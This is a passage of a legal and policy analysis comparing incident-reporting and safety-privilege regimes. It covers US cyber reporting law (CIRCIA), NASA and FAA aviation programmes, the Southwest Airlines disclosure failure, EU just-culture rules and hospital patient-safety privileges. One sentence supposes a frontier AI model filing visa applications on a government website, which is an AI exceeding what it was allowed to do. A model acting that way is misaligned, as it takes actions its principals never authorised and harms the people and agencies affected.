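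The exception matters more as the government reduces duplicate reporting. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). One way to reduce duplication is for other regulators to accept the CISA report, but the use bar then no longer applies to them.

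A company need not report to CISA if it already reports substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar time and the two agencies have an agreement to share reports. According to the National Law Review (2026), the company must check for itself that an agreement applies. But a company that relies on this exception has not reported "directly to the Agency" (CISA), so the bar on regulatory use does not cover its report, and the other agency can use it. Filing separately with CISA takes more work, but the bar then covers that report. The other agency can still use whatever the company files with it.

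### What happens to a company that stays silent

CIRCIA sets no fine for missing the reporting deadline. If CISA has reason to believe that a company has failed to report, perhaps from a news story or another agency, it first asks the company for information. The law treats the answer as an ordinary report, so regulators face the same bar on using it. A company that says nothing until CISA asks therefore keeps that protection as long as it then answers properly.

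If the company does not answer within 72 hours, or answers inadequately, the CISA director may issue a subpoena. The director cannot delegate this power. If the company ignores the subpoena, the attorney general can ask a court to enforce it, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

Information that CISA gets by subpoena can lose the protection. If the director finds that the facts may justify a regulatory enforcement action or a criminal prosecution, CISA may send them to the attorney general or the relevant federal regulator, who may use them for that purpose. In using these powers, the director must consider how hard it was to tell whether a reportable incident had occurred and whether the company knew CISA's procedures.

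This gives companies a reason to answer the first request, but a weaker reason to report on time. A company that expects CISA never to learn of an incident may decide to wait, since waiting has few consequences unless the company also ignores the request.

### The final rule

The reporting duties are not yet in force because Congress made them depend on a final rule. Congress gave CISA 18 months from the April 2024 proposal to issue that rule, but CISA missed the resulting October 2025 deadline and a later target of September 2026. The White House received the rule for review on 1 October 2026, according to its *Executive Order Review Search Results* (2026), and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

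The draft under review is not public, according to Mondaq's *Last Call For Public Comment On DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so companies do not know whether CISA has narrowed the proposal. They had objected to its scope, cost and overlap with other rules. CISA estimated that the 2024 version would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). CISA can change who must report and what they must keep, but it cannot remove the use bar or the evidence clause, because they are in the statute.

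CIRCIA's bar on regulators using incident reports already appears to protect companies that report intrusions to CISA voluntarily. The Act gives voluntary reports the same safeguards as mandatory ones, and the clause that postpones the reporting duties does not mention voluntary reports. A company's lawyers would still want CISA to confirm the protection in writing.

### Evidence that the report helped to find

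The hardest question under both statutes is whether they prevent derivative use, such as a subpoena for the logs that a report mentions.

In its 1972 *Kastigar* decision, the Supreme Court considered whether witnesses who are compelled to testify must also be protected from prosecution for the events they describe. Charles Kastigar and Michael Stewart had refused to testify before a federal grand jury in California, although a judge had granted them immunity under a 1970 statute. The statute barred the government from using their testimony, or any information "directly or indirectly derived" from it, in a criminal case against them. It still allowed the government to prosecute them using other evidence, which they argued violated the Fifth Amendment. The Court rejected their argument by five votes to two, reasoning that a witness whose words could yield neither evidence nor leads was in the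 same position as one who had stayed silent.

A defendant need only show that he testified under immunity about matters related to the prosecution. The prosecutor must then prove that her evidence came from an independent source, and denying that she used the testimony is not enough. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought even this rule too weak, because only the government knows how it found its evidence. Information could take a "long and winding" path through an investigating agency, and an honest prosecutor might not know that a colleague's tip had come from the testimony.

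The burden can be heavy. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, gave televised testimony to Congress under immunity in 1987. Prosecutors had sealed the evidence they already held, and a jury convicted him two years later. In 1990 a federal appeals court set the convictions aside because the trial judge had not made sure that witnesses' evidence was unaffected by what they had heard North say. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1991.

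Neither cyber statute contains the words "directly or indirectly derived", and neither assigns the burden of proving where a regulator's evidence came from. CIRCIA still bars more than quoting the report, since its restriction covers "information" about the incident. A company could argue that a regulator who opens an investigation because of a report is using that information to regulate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Proposes Sweeping Cyber Incident Reporting for U.S. Companies* similarly interprets the proposed rule as limiting the use of reports "as a basis for regulatory investigation".

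The regulator would answer that it got the logs through its subpoena, not "solely through reporting". The evidence clause supports that answer, because Congress expressly left records open to discovery unless the company created them for the report. On balance, the text seems to protect the report and its contents but leave the underlying facts available to anyone who can get them another way. A company cannot use the Constitution to protect those facts, because it has no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination.

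### A report and a customer's complaint

Suppose CIRCIA's duties apply to a company that sells concert tickets. On 3 March the company discovers that intruders have copied its customers' records. On 5 March it reports to CISA that the intruders used the password of a contractor whose account had no two-factor authentication. CISA passes the report to the FTC the next day. On 20 March a customer complains to the FTC that someone has used a card number she gave only to the ticket company.

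The FTC has now learned of the breach from two sources, so it no longer knows of it "solely" through the incident report. It can open an investigation based on the complaint and demand all records of unauthorised access since January. The logs and the forensic report will show the contractor's password and the missing check. The FTC can then claim that the company's security was unfair to consumers without citing the incident report.

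The case is harder if the FTC's first demand asks only for that contractor's login records. The customer knew nothing about a contractor, so this detail must have come from the report. Under the *Kastigar* rule, the FTC would have to prove that it had another source, and it probably could not use the records. Under CIRCIA, the company would probably have to raise the objection and persuade a judge that the demand was a forbidden use. To do that, the company would need to know that the official who drafted the demand had read the report, and the FTC holds the files that would show this.

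If the broad demand had instead come from a separate team of investigators who had seen only the complaint, the FTC would satisfy even the *Kastigar* standard. An agency can therefore protect its cases by keeping its investigators away from CISA reports and recording the date and source of every lead. CIRCIA does not require this separation.

The company would be in a much better position if no customer had complained, but perhaps not for long. State data-breach laws usually require a company that has lost card numbers to notify its customers, and some of them will then complain. The use bar therefore helps companies most with incidents that outsiders never see, such as an intrusion into a power station's control system that the operator stops in time.

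### German and EU rules on notification

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) creates the same conflict. An organisation that controls personal data must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The authority can fine the organisation for failing to notify and for poor security that the notification reveals.

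Under section 43(4) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, authorities may use a data breach notification in administrative fine proceedings against the notifier only with the notifier's consent. Section 42(4) applies the same rule to criminal proceedings. Both sections also cover the message that the organisation must send to the people affected when the risk to them is high. The protection extends to the notifier's close relatives, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of a person's right not to incriminate himself. But the notifier is usually a company, and as worded the rule also protects companies, which have no privilege against self-incrimination under the US Constitution.

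If the ticket company were German, the authority could read its notification and order it to add the login check, but could not use the notification to fine it without the company's consent. The company might consent because the GDPR requires an authority setting a fine to consider whether the organisation reported its own breach.

German lawyers disagree about whether the data protection rule also bars regulators from using a notification as a lead. The statute uses the verb *verwenden*, to use, where German procedural law often has *verwerten*, to rely on something as evidence. The legislature chose *verwenden* in the insolvency code to stop prosecutors from using a bankrupt debtor's compelled answers to start an investigation, and some lawyers read the data protection rule the same way. Others think it covers only the notification itself. Some also question whether a member state may restrict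 GDPR fines at all. The customer's complaint would be a separate source on any of these views.

The GDPR also requires every organisation to document its breaches so that the authority can check compliance, and the German provision does not mention this record. The provision does not stop customers from suing for damages either, whereas CIRCIA would keep the report itself out of their lawsuit.

The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, known as NIS2, gives reports much less protection. Companies in important sectors must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Under Article 23, "the mere act of notification shall not subject the notifying entity to increased liability." This resembles CIRCIA's rule that nobody can sue a company for filing, but it covers only the act of notifying,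 so regulators can still use what the company wrote.

If national law set no stricter rule, a regulator could learn from the notification on Tuesday that the ticket company had no second login check, order an audit on Wednesday and eventually fine the company for inadequate security. The fine would be no higher than if the regulator had found the weakness itself, but the regulator might never have looked without the notification.

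## Aviation reports: waived penalties and a recipient that cannot punish

The cyber laws let regulators read a company's report but restrict how they may use it. The oldest reporting system in American aviation instead sends reports to NASA, which does not license or punish pilots.

The system grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a reporting programme after the investigation revealed how little information the parties had shared.

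The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so it was a poor choice to receive reports of their mistakes. It launched the programme on 30 April 1975, and by August it had agreed that NASA would receive and analyse the reports. The FAA reasoned that more people would report because NASA could keep everyone involved anonymous, according to the latest version of its advisory circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

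### What happens to a pilot's report

Suppose a controller clears a pilot to climb to 10,000 feet, but the pilot mishears and climbs to 11,000. She describes the mistake on a NASA form, on paper or online. A detachable strip on the form carries her name and contact details.

NASA's staff first screen the report for crimes, accidents and urgent hazards. If the report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing instruction that could mislead the next crew too, they remove the identifying details and promptly warn the FAA. They can use the strip to contact the pilot if they need to know more. They then date-stamp the strip and return it to her as a receipt, without keeping a copy. They also delete anything else in the report that could identify her or the other people involved. NASA publishes findings from the reports, although fewer than 20% of the reports enter its database, according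 to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for the reports, and NASA has promised not to hand them over. Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations also bars the FAA from using a report, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Neither of the cyber statutes explicitly bars derivative use.

This rule is also easier to follow than the *Kastigar* rule, because the FAA's investigators have never seen the report and so rarely have to prove where their evidence came from. In 2021 the FAA said that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

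Section 91.25 binds only the FAA, so it would not stop a plaintiff from demanding the report. But NASA could not tell the plaintiff who wrote it. The plaintiff would have to find the pilot by other means and question her under oath.

De-identification works well in aviation because thousands of crews make similar mistakes, but it would work badly for frontier AI. If a report described a model that had filed visa applications on a government website, readers could guess the developer even with the name removed.

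### When the FAA already knows

The FAA often learns of a mistake without the report. In the example, the controller would see the wrong altitude on the radar screen and could report it, and the FAA could then open a case using the radar data. At that point the pilot needs the sanction waiver, a separate promise in the circular. The FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

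- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacks the competence to hold a licence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in any enforcement case during the previous five years.
- She proves that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known of it.

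The returned strip proves that the pilot filed a report. The FAA treats filing as evidence of a "constructive attitude", and AOPA notes that pilots often file to obtain the waiver. A pilot can file as many reports as she likes, but if the FAA finds a violation and waives the penalty, that finding disqualifies her from another waiver for any violation in the next five years.

The first condition causes the most trouble, and AOPA's *NASA's potentially complicating caveat* is about it. Few pilots intend to break a rule, but a deliberate decision can lead to a violation. In *Ferguson v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1982), a federal appeals court upheld the suspension of an airline captain who had landed a jet at the wrong town in Wyoming. The court said that a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude because he misreads his instruments acts inadvertently, but one who chooses not to look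 at them does not. On this reading, the pilot who misheard the controller should keep her waiver, but she might lose it if she had been unsure of the number and decided not to ask.

Neither the waiver nor the use bar covers accidents or crimes. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. It leaves the names on these reports, so prosecutors can identify a pilot who describes a crime on the form.

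The use bar is also legally stronger than the waiver. It is a binding regulation that the FAA can change only through a formal process, while the waiver exists only in the circular, which by its own terms lacks the force of law.

### Programmes that airlines run with the FAA

NASA's system suits individuals, but an airline cannot learn from it which of its crews need training. The FAA therefore also supports programmes within companies. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, counted at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

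The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) is based on a written agreement between an airline or repair company, the FAA and usually a union. An employee reports to a programme manager at the company, who passes the report to a committee with one member from management, one from the workforce and one from the FAA. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the committee decides by consensus whether to accept the report and what the employee must do to prevent a repeat, such as retraining or counselling. Consensus means that every member finds the decision acceptable, even if some would prefer a different one. If the members cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides.

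The FAA takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts, and it does not record a violation, so she is better protected than she would be under NASA's waiver. She must complete the corrective action. If she does not, the committee excludes her report and the FAA may investigate. A colleague named in the report, such as her co-pilot, may get a chance to file his own. If he declines, the committee refers his possible violation to the FAA.

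How an excluded report may be used depends on why it was excluded. If it appears to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification, the FAA may use everything in it as evidence, including the committee's interviews, and the company may use it to discipline the employee. If the committee excludes a report because the employee acted recklessly or knowingly broke a rule, the FAA may not use the report itself, but it may take the date, flight number, aircraft and apparent violation from it and open an independent investigation. The FAA explicitly permits this derivative use, whereas the NASA regulation prohibits it.

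The FAA inspector sits on a committee that reads the raw reports, an arrangement that NASA's design was meant to avoid. Employees accept this partly because their union also has a seat and because the FAA has agreed in advance what it will do. However, any party can withdraw from that agreement at any time and for any reason. The agreement also does not bind plaintiffs, and courts have disagreed about whether plaintiffs can obtain these reports.

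With flight-data monitoring, an airline can find safety problems without anyone reporting them. It collects the data its aircraft record on each flight and looks for patterns, such as a runway that crews often approach too fast. The industry calls this flight operational quality assurance, and an FAA enforcement order (2007) lists it among the agency's voluntary safety programmes. Under section 13.401 of the aviation regulations, an airline with an approved programme must have procedures for correcting the problems it finds and must give the FAA aggregated data. The FAA may not use the data in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

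### What an airline must repair

ASAP and NASA mainly protect individuals. An airline that discovers its own violation uses the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, in which it reports directly to the FAA office that supervises it. To avoid a penalty under the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), the airline must stop the violation immediately and notify the FAA within 24 hours of detecting the apparent violation, before the FAA learns of it in another way. The violation must not have been reckless or intentional, and it must not cast doubt on whether the airline is qualified to operate.

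The last and most demanding condition is that the airline propose what the FAA calls a comprehensive fix, a set of changes with a timetable that will prevent the violation from recurring. Suppose an airline finds that it missed an inspection on three aircraft because a clerk typed the wrong date into its maintenance software. Inspecting the three aircraft ends the violation, but it does not stop the next clerk from making the same error. The airline might have to change the software so that it rejects impossible dates, then audit its records to confirm that the change worked. The FAA closes the case only after the audit, and it can reopen the case if the airline did not do everything it agreed to.

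An airline that repeats a violation can lose the protection. Under a 2012 statute, the FAA must check whether an inspector has already found, or the airline has already disclosed, a violation with the same root cause. If the airline has a history of such violations, the FAA can refuse to accept its later disclosures on that subject.

An airline has to file its disclosure before it knows whether the FAA will accept it. If the FAA rejects the report because it doesn't meet the conditions for acceptance, it will investigate and may use the entire report as evidence. The airline's lawyer therefore has 24 hours to judge whether the FAA will regard the violation as reckless and the repair as adequate. CIRCIA protects an incident report regardless of how the company has behaved, so a company's lawyer can predict whether the report will be protected.

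The programme also excludes disclosures that other rules require, such as manufacturers' mandatory reports of certain defects, so the FAA waives penalties only for information it might not otherwise receive.

### Southwest Airlines

The programme failed most seriously at Southwest Airlines. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to inspect older 737s regularly for fuselage cracks. On 14 March 2007 Southwest discovered that it had missed these inspections, and the next day it told its principal maintenance inspector, the FAA official who supervised its maintenance.

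The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) describes what he did. FAA rules required Southwest to ground the 46 affected aircraft, but he did not instruct it to. He encouraged the airline to file a voluntary disclosure, which would spare it a penalty, and the FAA accepted the disclosure on 19 March. Southwest stated that it had inspected or grounded all the affected aircraft, but it kept flying some of them. In the eight days after it first told the FAA, these aircraft made 1,451 flights and carried an estimated 145,000 passengers. When Southwest inspected them, it found cracks in five. The Inspector General estimated that aircraft had flown in violation of the order for up to nine months, carrying six million passengers.

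Two FAA inspectors exposed the case, which became public in 2008. James Oberstar, who chaired the House transportation committee, alleged a wider problem. AIN (2008), an aviation news service, reported his claim that at least 117 Southwest aircraft had carried passengers in violation of the rules, 47 of them overdue for fuselage inspections and 70 for rudder control inspections.

On 6 March 2008 the FAA proposed a penalty of $10.2 million against Southwest. The airline's president, Gary Kelly, conceded the error but said the penalty surprised him, because Southwest had disclosed the problem voluntarily and agreed the repair with the FAA (AIN's *FAA 'Willing to Accept' $10.2 Million from Southwest* (2008)). He had some reason for surprise, since an FAA official had recommended the disclosure and the FAA had accepted it. But the programme required an airline to stop a violation on discovering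 it, and Southwest had kept flying. The proposed penalty covered 59,791 flights, nearly all of which must have taken place before the disclosure. A valid disclosure would have protected the airline from penalties for those flights, so continuing to fly greatly increased its exposure.

AviationPros reported that Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009, a sum that would double if the airline failed to make the promised safety improvements. FlightGlobal reported 13 of these requirements.

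The Inspector General blamed the FAA's supervision more than the idea of voluntary disclosure. The same inspector could accept and close a disclosure, and nobody above him had to read it. Southwest's manager for regulatory compliance, who ran its disclosure programme, had worked for that inspector at the FAA and joined the airline within two weeks of leaving. Southwest had violated four safety orders a total of eight times since December 2006. The FAA had repeatedly accepted its disclosures without making sure the airline had fixed the underlying cause. Inspectors had not reviewed the airline's system for complying with such orders since 1999.

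The FAA treated its own inspectors worse than it treated the airline. After one of the two inspectors raised concerns, someone filed an anonymous complaint against him, and the FAA removed him from oversight duties for five months. Investigators never substantiated the complaint. The FAA had concluded from internal reviews as early as April 2007 that the supervisor was complicit, but it moved the supervisor to another office and didn't open a case against Southwest until November.

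The FAA accepted six of the Inspector General's eight recommendations, including a second signature on each disclosure and a check that the airline had corrected the cause. It declined to rotate supervisors between airlines, saying that rotating the principal inspectors alone would cost $12 million a year. It only partly accepted the proposal for an independent office to investigate its employees' safety concerns.

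The second signature did not solve the problem. In March 2010 the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2010), which handles federal whistleblowers' disclosures, reported that the FAA had again knowingly let Southwest disclose a violation and keep flying the aircraft. Years later, an FAA investigation found that the agency's Southwest office had wrongly accepted several events into a voluntary disclosure programme, including two accidents in 2019. The office had also knowingly let Southwest fly 88 aircraft with required inspections incomplete.

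Wei and Heim offer a general reason for failures of this kind. They compared nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that few reporting systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because the two aims usually call for opposite designs. The office supervising Southwest had to do both, keeping the airline willing to disclose problems while deciding which ones required enforcement.

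If Southwest had reported to NASA instead, NASA would have removed the airline's name and warned the industry about missed inspections, but it could not have grounded the 46 aircraft. A recipient that cannot punish usually cannot order repairs either. NASA's system works because the FAA has other ways to find and stop dangerous flying.

### Just culture in Europe

European law sends reports to the authority that can ground aircraft, but limits what that authority may do to the people who report. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers, ground handlers and others to report any event that may pose a significant risk to safety. They must do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of the event, normally to their employer, which then has up to 72 hours to tell the authority. A voluntary channel covers lesser events and other hazards.

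The employer must also analyse the event. If it finds a risk, it must send the authority its preliminary results and planned corrections within 30 days of the original report and, in principle, its final results within three months. The authority can require further action if the correction is inadequate. A European airline must therefore fix the problem whether or not it wants protection, whereas an American airline agrees to a comprehensive fix to avoid a penalty.

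Article 15 allows governments, companies and the EU's aviation agency to use the reports only to maintain or improve safety, not to attribute blame or liability. Article 16 requires national databases to leave out people's names and other personal details. Company names can stay, because the regulation requires their removal only in a stricter process it calls anonymisation. An authority can therefore see that an airline keeps missing inspections without learning which mechanic missed them.

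The protection for individuals follows a principle the aviation industry calls just culture. Under this principle, employers and authorities should not punish front-line staff for actions or decisions that match their experience and training, but they should not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. A mechanic who misreads a table and overtightens a bolt has made an honest error, unlike one who signs for an inspection he never carried out.

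Article 16 turns this principle into three rules. Governments must not start proceedings over an inadvertent violation that they learned of only because someone reported it under the regulation. If they do bring disciplinary or administrative proceedings, they may not use the report against the person who filed it or anyone it mentions. Employers may not penalise their staff for what a report contains. A person loses all three protections for wilful misconduct, or for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. This test is much harder for an authority to meet than the FAA's test of inadvertence. For example, a pilot who was unsure of her altitude and did not ask might lose the FAA's waiver but would probably keep her protection under Article 16.

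She would also benefit from the wording of the first rule. In the United States, the controller's report gives the FAA an independent reason to open a case. In Europe, the controller must report under the same regulation, so the authority would still have learned of the violation only through the protected system.

It is less clear whether companies are protected. The ban on using reports to attribute blame applies to information about the airline as well as its staff. The rule against starting proceedings does not specify whose violations it covers, so an airline could try to invoke it. But the regulation defines a reporter as a natural person, and its preamble justifies the rule by citing individuals' fear of incriminating themselves. An authority could reasonably answer that the drafters meant to protect the mechanic, not his employer. Authorities can still take any action that safety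 requires, such as grounding an aircraft or ordering retraining.

The protection has two large gaps. The rule against starting proceedings is subject to national criminal law, so a prosecutor may still act if the country's law allows it. Governments must arrange in advance how their aviation and judicial authorities will cooperate, but they set the terms themselves. Each country must also name a body to which employees can complain if someone misuses a report. Britain kept Article 16 after leaving the EU, and its Civil Aviation Authority can review companies' internal just culture rules (*Protection of the information source*).

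The other gap concerns lawsuits by injured passengers. The preamble leaves their right to sue to national law, although countries may extend the bar on using reports to civil cases. Unless a country has done so, its rules of evidence determine whether a passenger's lawyer can submit the pilot's report as evidence.

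## Privileges that keep safety records out of private lawsuits

A rule that bars only officials from using a safety report does not restrict private litigants. A European aviation authority, for example, may not use a pilot's report to punish her, but a passenger seeking compensation for an injury can ask a court to make the airline hand over the report in discovery.

A privilege can keep a safety record out of private lawsuits because it binds the court as well as officials. The passenger can still sue, but he can't use the protected document, which may be the most useful one. CIRCIA's evidence clause protects cyber incident reports in this way. Decades earlier, Congress had restricted the use in court of evidence from air crash investigations.

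### Official accident reports

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and determines their probable cause. Title 49 of the U.S. Code prohibits using any part of an NTSB accident report in a suit for damages over a matter the report mentions. The rule goes back at least to a 1958 aviation statute.

The Board's regulation, reproduced in the eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, distinguishes two documents. The Board accident report contains the finding of probable cause and cannot be used in a lawsuit. The factual accident report contains the results of the investigator's work, and either side may use it. If an investigator photographs a cracked rotor blade and the Board concludes that a mechanic missed the crack, a lawyer for a victim's widow can show the jury the photograph but not the conclusion.

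A litigant who wants to prove what the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded about an accident has to hire an expert to reach that conclusion independently. In a case between Olympic Air and a helicopter parts company, a federal court in Washington State struck out both the NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

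This rule protects the investigation more than it protects any company. Airlines and manufacturers lend the NTSB engineers who know the aircraft, and they would have a strong reason to influence those engineers if the Board's finding could decide a lawsuit. The English Court of Appeal took the opposite view in *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), when it let a dead passenger's family rely on the official report into the crash of a vintage biplane.

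### Patient safety work product

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 covers what hospitals and other health care providers write about their own mistakes, whereas the NTSB rule covers a report that the government writes. Congress passed the act after the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year, mostly because of faulty systems rather than reckless staff. Hospitals had little incentive to share their analyses of errors because a patient's lawyer might obtain them.

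Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose of a blood thinner because two vials look alike, and records the dose in the patient's chart. The hospital's safety staff interview her, work out why the vials were side by side, and send their analysis to a patient safety organisation, which collects such reports from several providers and advises them on prevention. The patient's lawyer can use the chart as ordinary evidence but cannot obtain the analysis, because it is "patient safety work product".

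The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* defines "patient safety work product" to include data, reports, analyses and statements that a hospital assembled for reporting to a patient safety organisation, did report, and that could improve care. The definition also covers material that shows the deliberations or analysis of the hospital's "patient safety evaluation system", its process for collecting and analysing information for such reports. The hospital need not report these deliberations to the organisation for them to qualify.

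The recipient must also be on a list kept by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS lists only organisations that mainly work to improve patient safety, have contracts with more than one provider, and are not health insurers. A hospital therefore cannot create the privilege by sending files to its own lawyer. Listed organisations must certify again every three years.

The protection applies in federal, state and local proceedings, whether civil, criminal or administrative, and it shields the material from subpoenas, discovery and public-records requests. Licensing boards cannot use the material to discipline a doctor. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable work product faces a civil penalty, which the statute set at up to $10,000 for each act.

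The privilege has few exceptions. A criminal court may use work product only after the judge has read it privately and found that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. Work product may also be released if every provider it names agrees. The Act forbids hospitals to punish employees for reporting in good faith, and an employee who sues to enforce that rule can use the material.

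The hospital may use the analysis for almost any internal purpose, including discipline. The nurse has no equivalent of the FAA's sanction waiver. The Act bars the hospital from dismissing her for making the report, but not from dismissing her for the overdose.

Charts, bills, discharge papers and "any other original patient or provider record" are never work product. Information that the hospital collects or keeps separately from its safety system is not work product either, even if the hospital sends a copy to a patient safety organisation. Most of the litigation concerns records that state law required a hospital to keep and that the hospital kept inside its safety system.

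### Records that state law also requires

Luvetta Goff died of complications from elective spine surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital in 2011. A surgical nurse filed a report the same day through the hospital's safety system, which sent its reports to a patient safety organisation every 45 days. Kentucky requires hospitals to keep incident reports, but this hospital appeared to have no other copy. Goff's estate sued three surgeons, who argued that the report was privileged.

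In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Justice Scott wrote that a hospital could not give state-required information a federal privilege by choosing which database to put it in. He said the trial judge should read the file privately, separate out what an incident report would normally contain, and give that to the estate. Justice Abramson, dissenting, agreed that the estate was entitled to the information but thought the hospital should have to supply it from its ordinary records. She argued that hospitals would be less willing to take part in the safety system if judges could search it.

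Only three of the six justices who sat supported Scott's reasoning, so it did not bind later courts, as the Supreme Court of Kentucky explained in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016). The court then moved towards Abramson's view. If a hospital has met its state obligations with separate documents, a judge has no reason to examine the records in the safety system.

The Florida Supreme Court went further in 2017 in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital*, a malpractice case. The hospital had handed over some reports but withheld others that it had put in its safety system and not yet sent to a patient safety organisation. The court ordered it to produce them. Amendment 7 to the state constitution, which voters approved in 2004, gives patients access to a provider's records of "any adverse medical incident", including one that could have caused injury but did not. The court reasoned that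 the reports were not work product because state law required them and the amendment opened them to patients. Justia's *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017) summarises the court's view that a hospital cannot shield documents by a "unilateral decision" about where to place them. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2017, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*.

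HHS had already complained in 2016 guidance that some providers were misusing the Act. They kept required records only in their safety systems, maintained that this satisfied the regulators, and then refused to disclose the records because they were privileged. HHS said the Act was not meant to help providers evade their obligations. *Initial Brief of Petitioners* (Newmark, Roberts and Leeder, 2023) quotes the guidance at length.

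That brief came from lawyers for the parents of a boy with cerebral palsy, who were trying to reverse a Florida appeal court. An employee of Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare had written a safety report about the boy twelve days after his birth. In *Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc. v. Wiles*, Judge Nordby (2022) held that the report was privileged and that the federal Act overrode Amendment 7. Unlike the *Charles* reports, this one had gone to a patient safety organisation, and at the time the boy had no diagnosed injury that would have triggered a report to the state. The parents replied that the hospital had admitted writing the report to comply with Florida's record-keeping rules. The case settled before the Florida Supreme Court decided it (American Association for Justice, *Wiles v. Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc*, 2023), so *Charles* stands but its reach is uncertain.

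The most important recent decision favours hospitals. BayCare, a Florida hospital group, dismissed a surgeon, Tara Loux, after she made surgical errors. She sued for employment discrimination and asked for its files on doctors who had also made errors but kept their jobs. The trial judge ordered BayCare to produce the files because it had not used them solely for reporting to a patient safety organisation. Writing for a federal appeals court in *In re BayCare Medical Group, Inc*, Judge Brasher (2024) found no "sole purpose" test in the statute. BayCare had also met its state duties with separate documents, which it kept outside the safety database. The trial judge then reconsidered and held the files privileged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital’s Patient Safety Data* (2024).

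In December 2025 the Kentucky Supreme Court decided whether a patient could obtain two hospital documents about her fall. Marietta Jones, who had liver disease, fractured her hip when she fell on the way to the bathroom. Her illness left her with no memory of the fall, and her medical record did not describe it. The hospital had an eight-page incident report, written that day, and a 40-page root cause analysis, a later study of why she fell. In *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen*, Justice Bisig (2025) held that the whole analysis was privileged, including its account of the facts. But Jones could have the incident report because a state regulation required hospitals to track incidents, even though the hospital had also sent the report to its patient safety organisation.

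Hospitals still lose privilege disputes if they cannot show how they made a document. In *Adams v. Bassett Healthcare Network*, New York's first appellate ruling on the Act, a nursing assistant said that his hospital had fired him for reporting unsafe conditions in a psychiatric unit. The hospital claimed that its incident reports, including his own, were privileged. *The Education Law Privilege Which Protects Hospital Quality-Review Proceedings Did Not Apply* (New York Appellate Digest, 2026) reports that the court ordered disclosure in April 2026. The court doubted that the federal Act covered his state employment claim, and said that in any case the hospital had not proved that the reports were work product. The hospital in Jones's case had more success with its root cause analysis because its director of patient safety swore to each element of the definition of work product.

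The safest course for a hospital is therefore to keep two sets of records, one for the state and one for the safety organisation. HHS has recommended this. Wei and Heim suggest something similar for AI, with one reporting system for learning and another for accountability.

### Airline reports and privileges that judges make

Congress has not given airlines a comparable privilege for the reports their employees file under ASAP, a programme in which the company, a union and the FAA review reports together, so airlines have asked judges to create one. Federal courts may recognise new privileges "in the light of reason and experience", but they rarely do, because each one keeps relevant evidence from a jury.

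After an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people, families' lawyers asked for the airline's ASAP reports. In 1997 a federal judge in Florida recognised a qualified privilege for the reports, which a plaintiff can overcome by showing enough need. The judge accepted that pilots would report less if passengers' lawyers could read their reports, and held that the families had not shown a need that outweighed that harm.

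Comair made the same argument in Kentucky and lost. In August 2006 one of its jets took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, one that was too short, and 49 of the 50 people aboard died. The families sued, and in 2008 the federal court hearing their claims refused to create a privilege for Comair's ASAP reports. Congress had restricted what the FAA could release from voluntary safety programmes but had not exempted airlines from discovery, and the court left it to Congress to decide whether to add that exemption.

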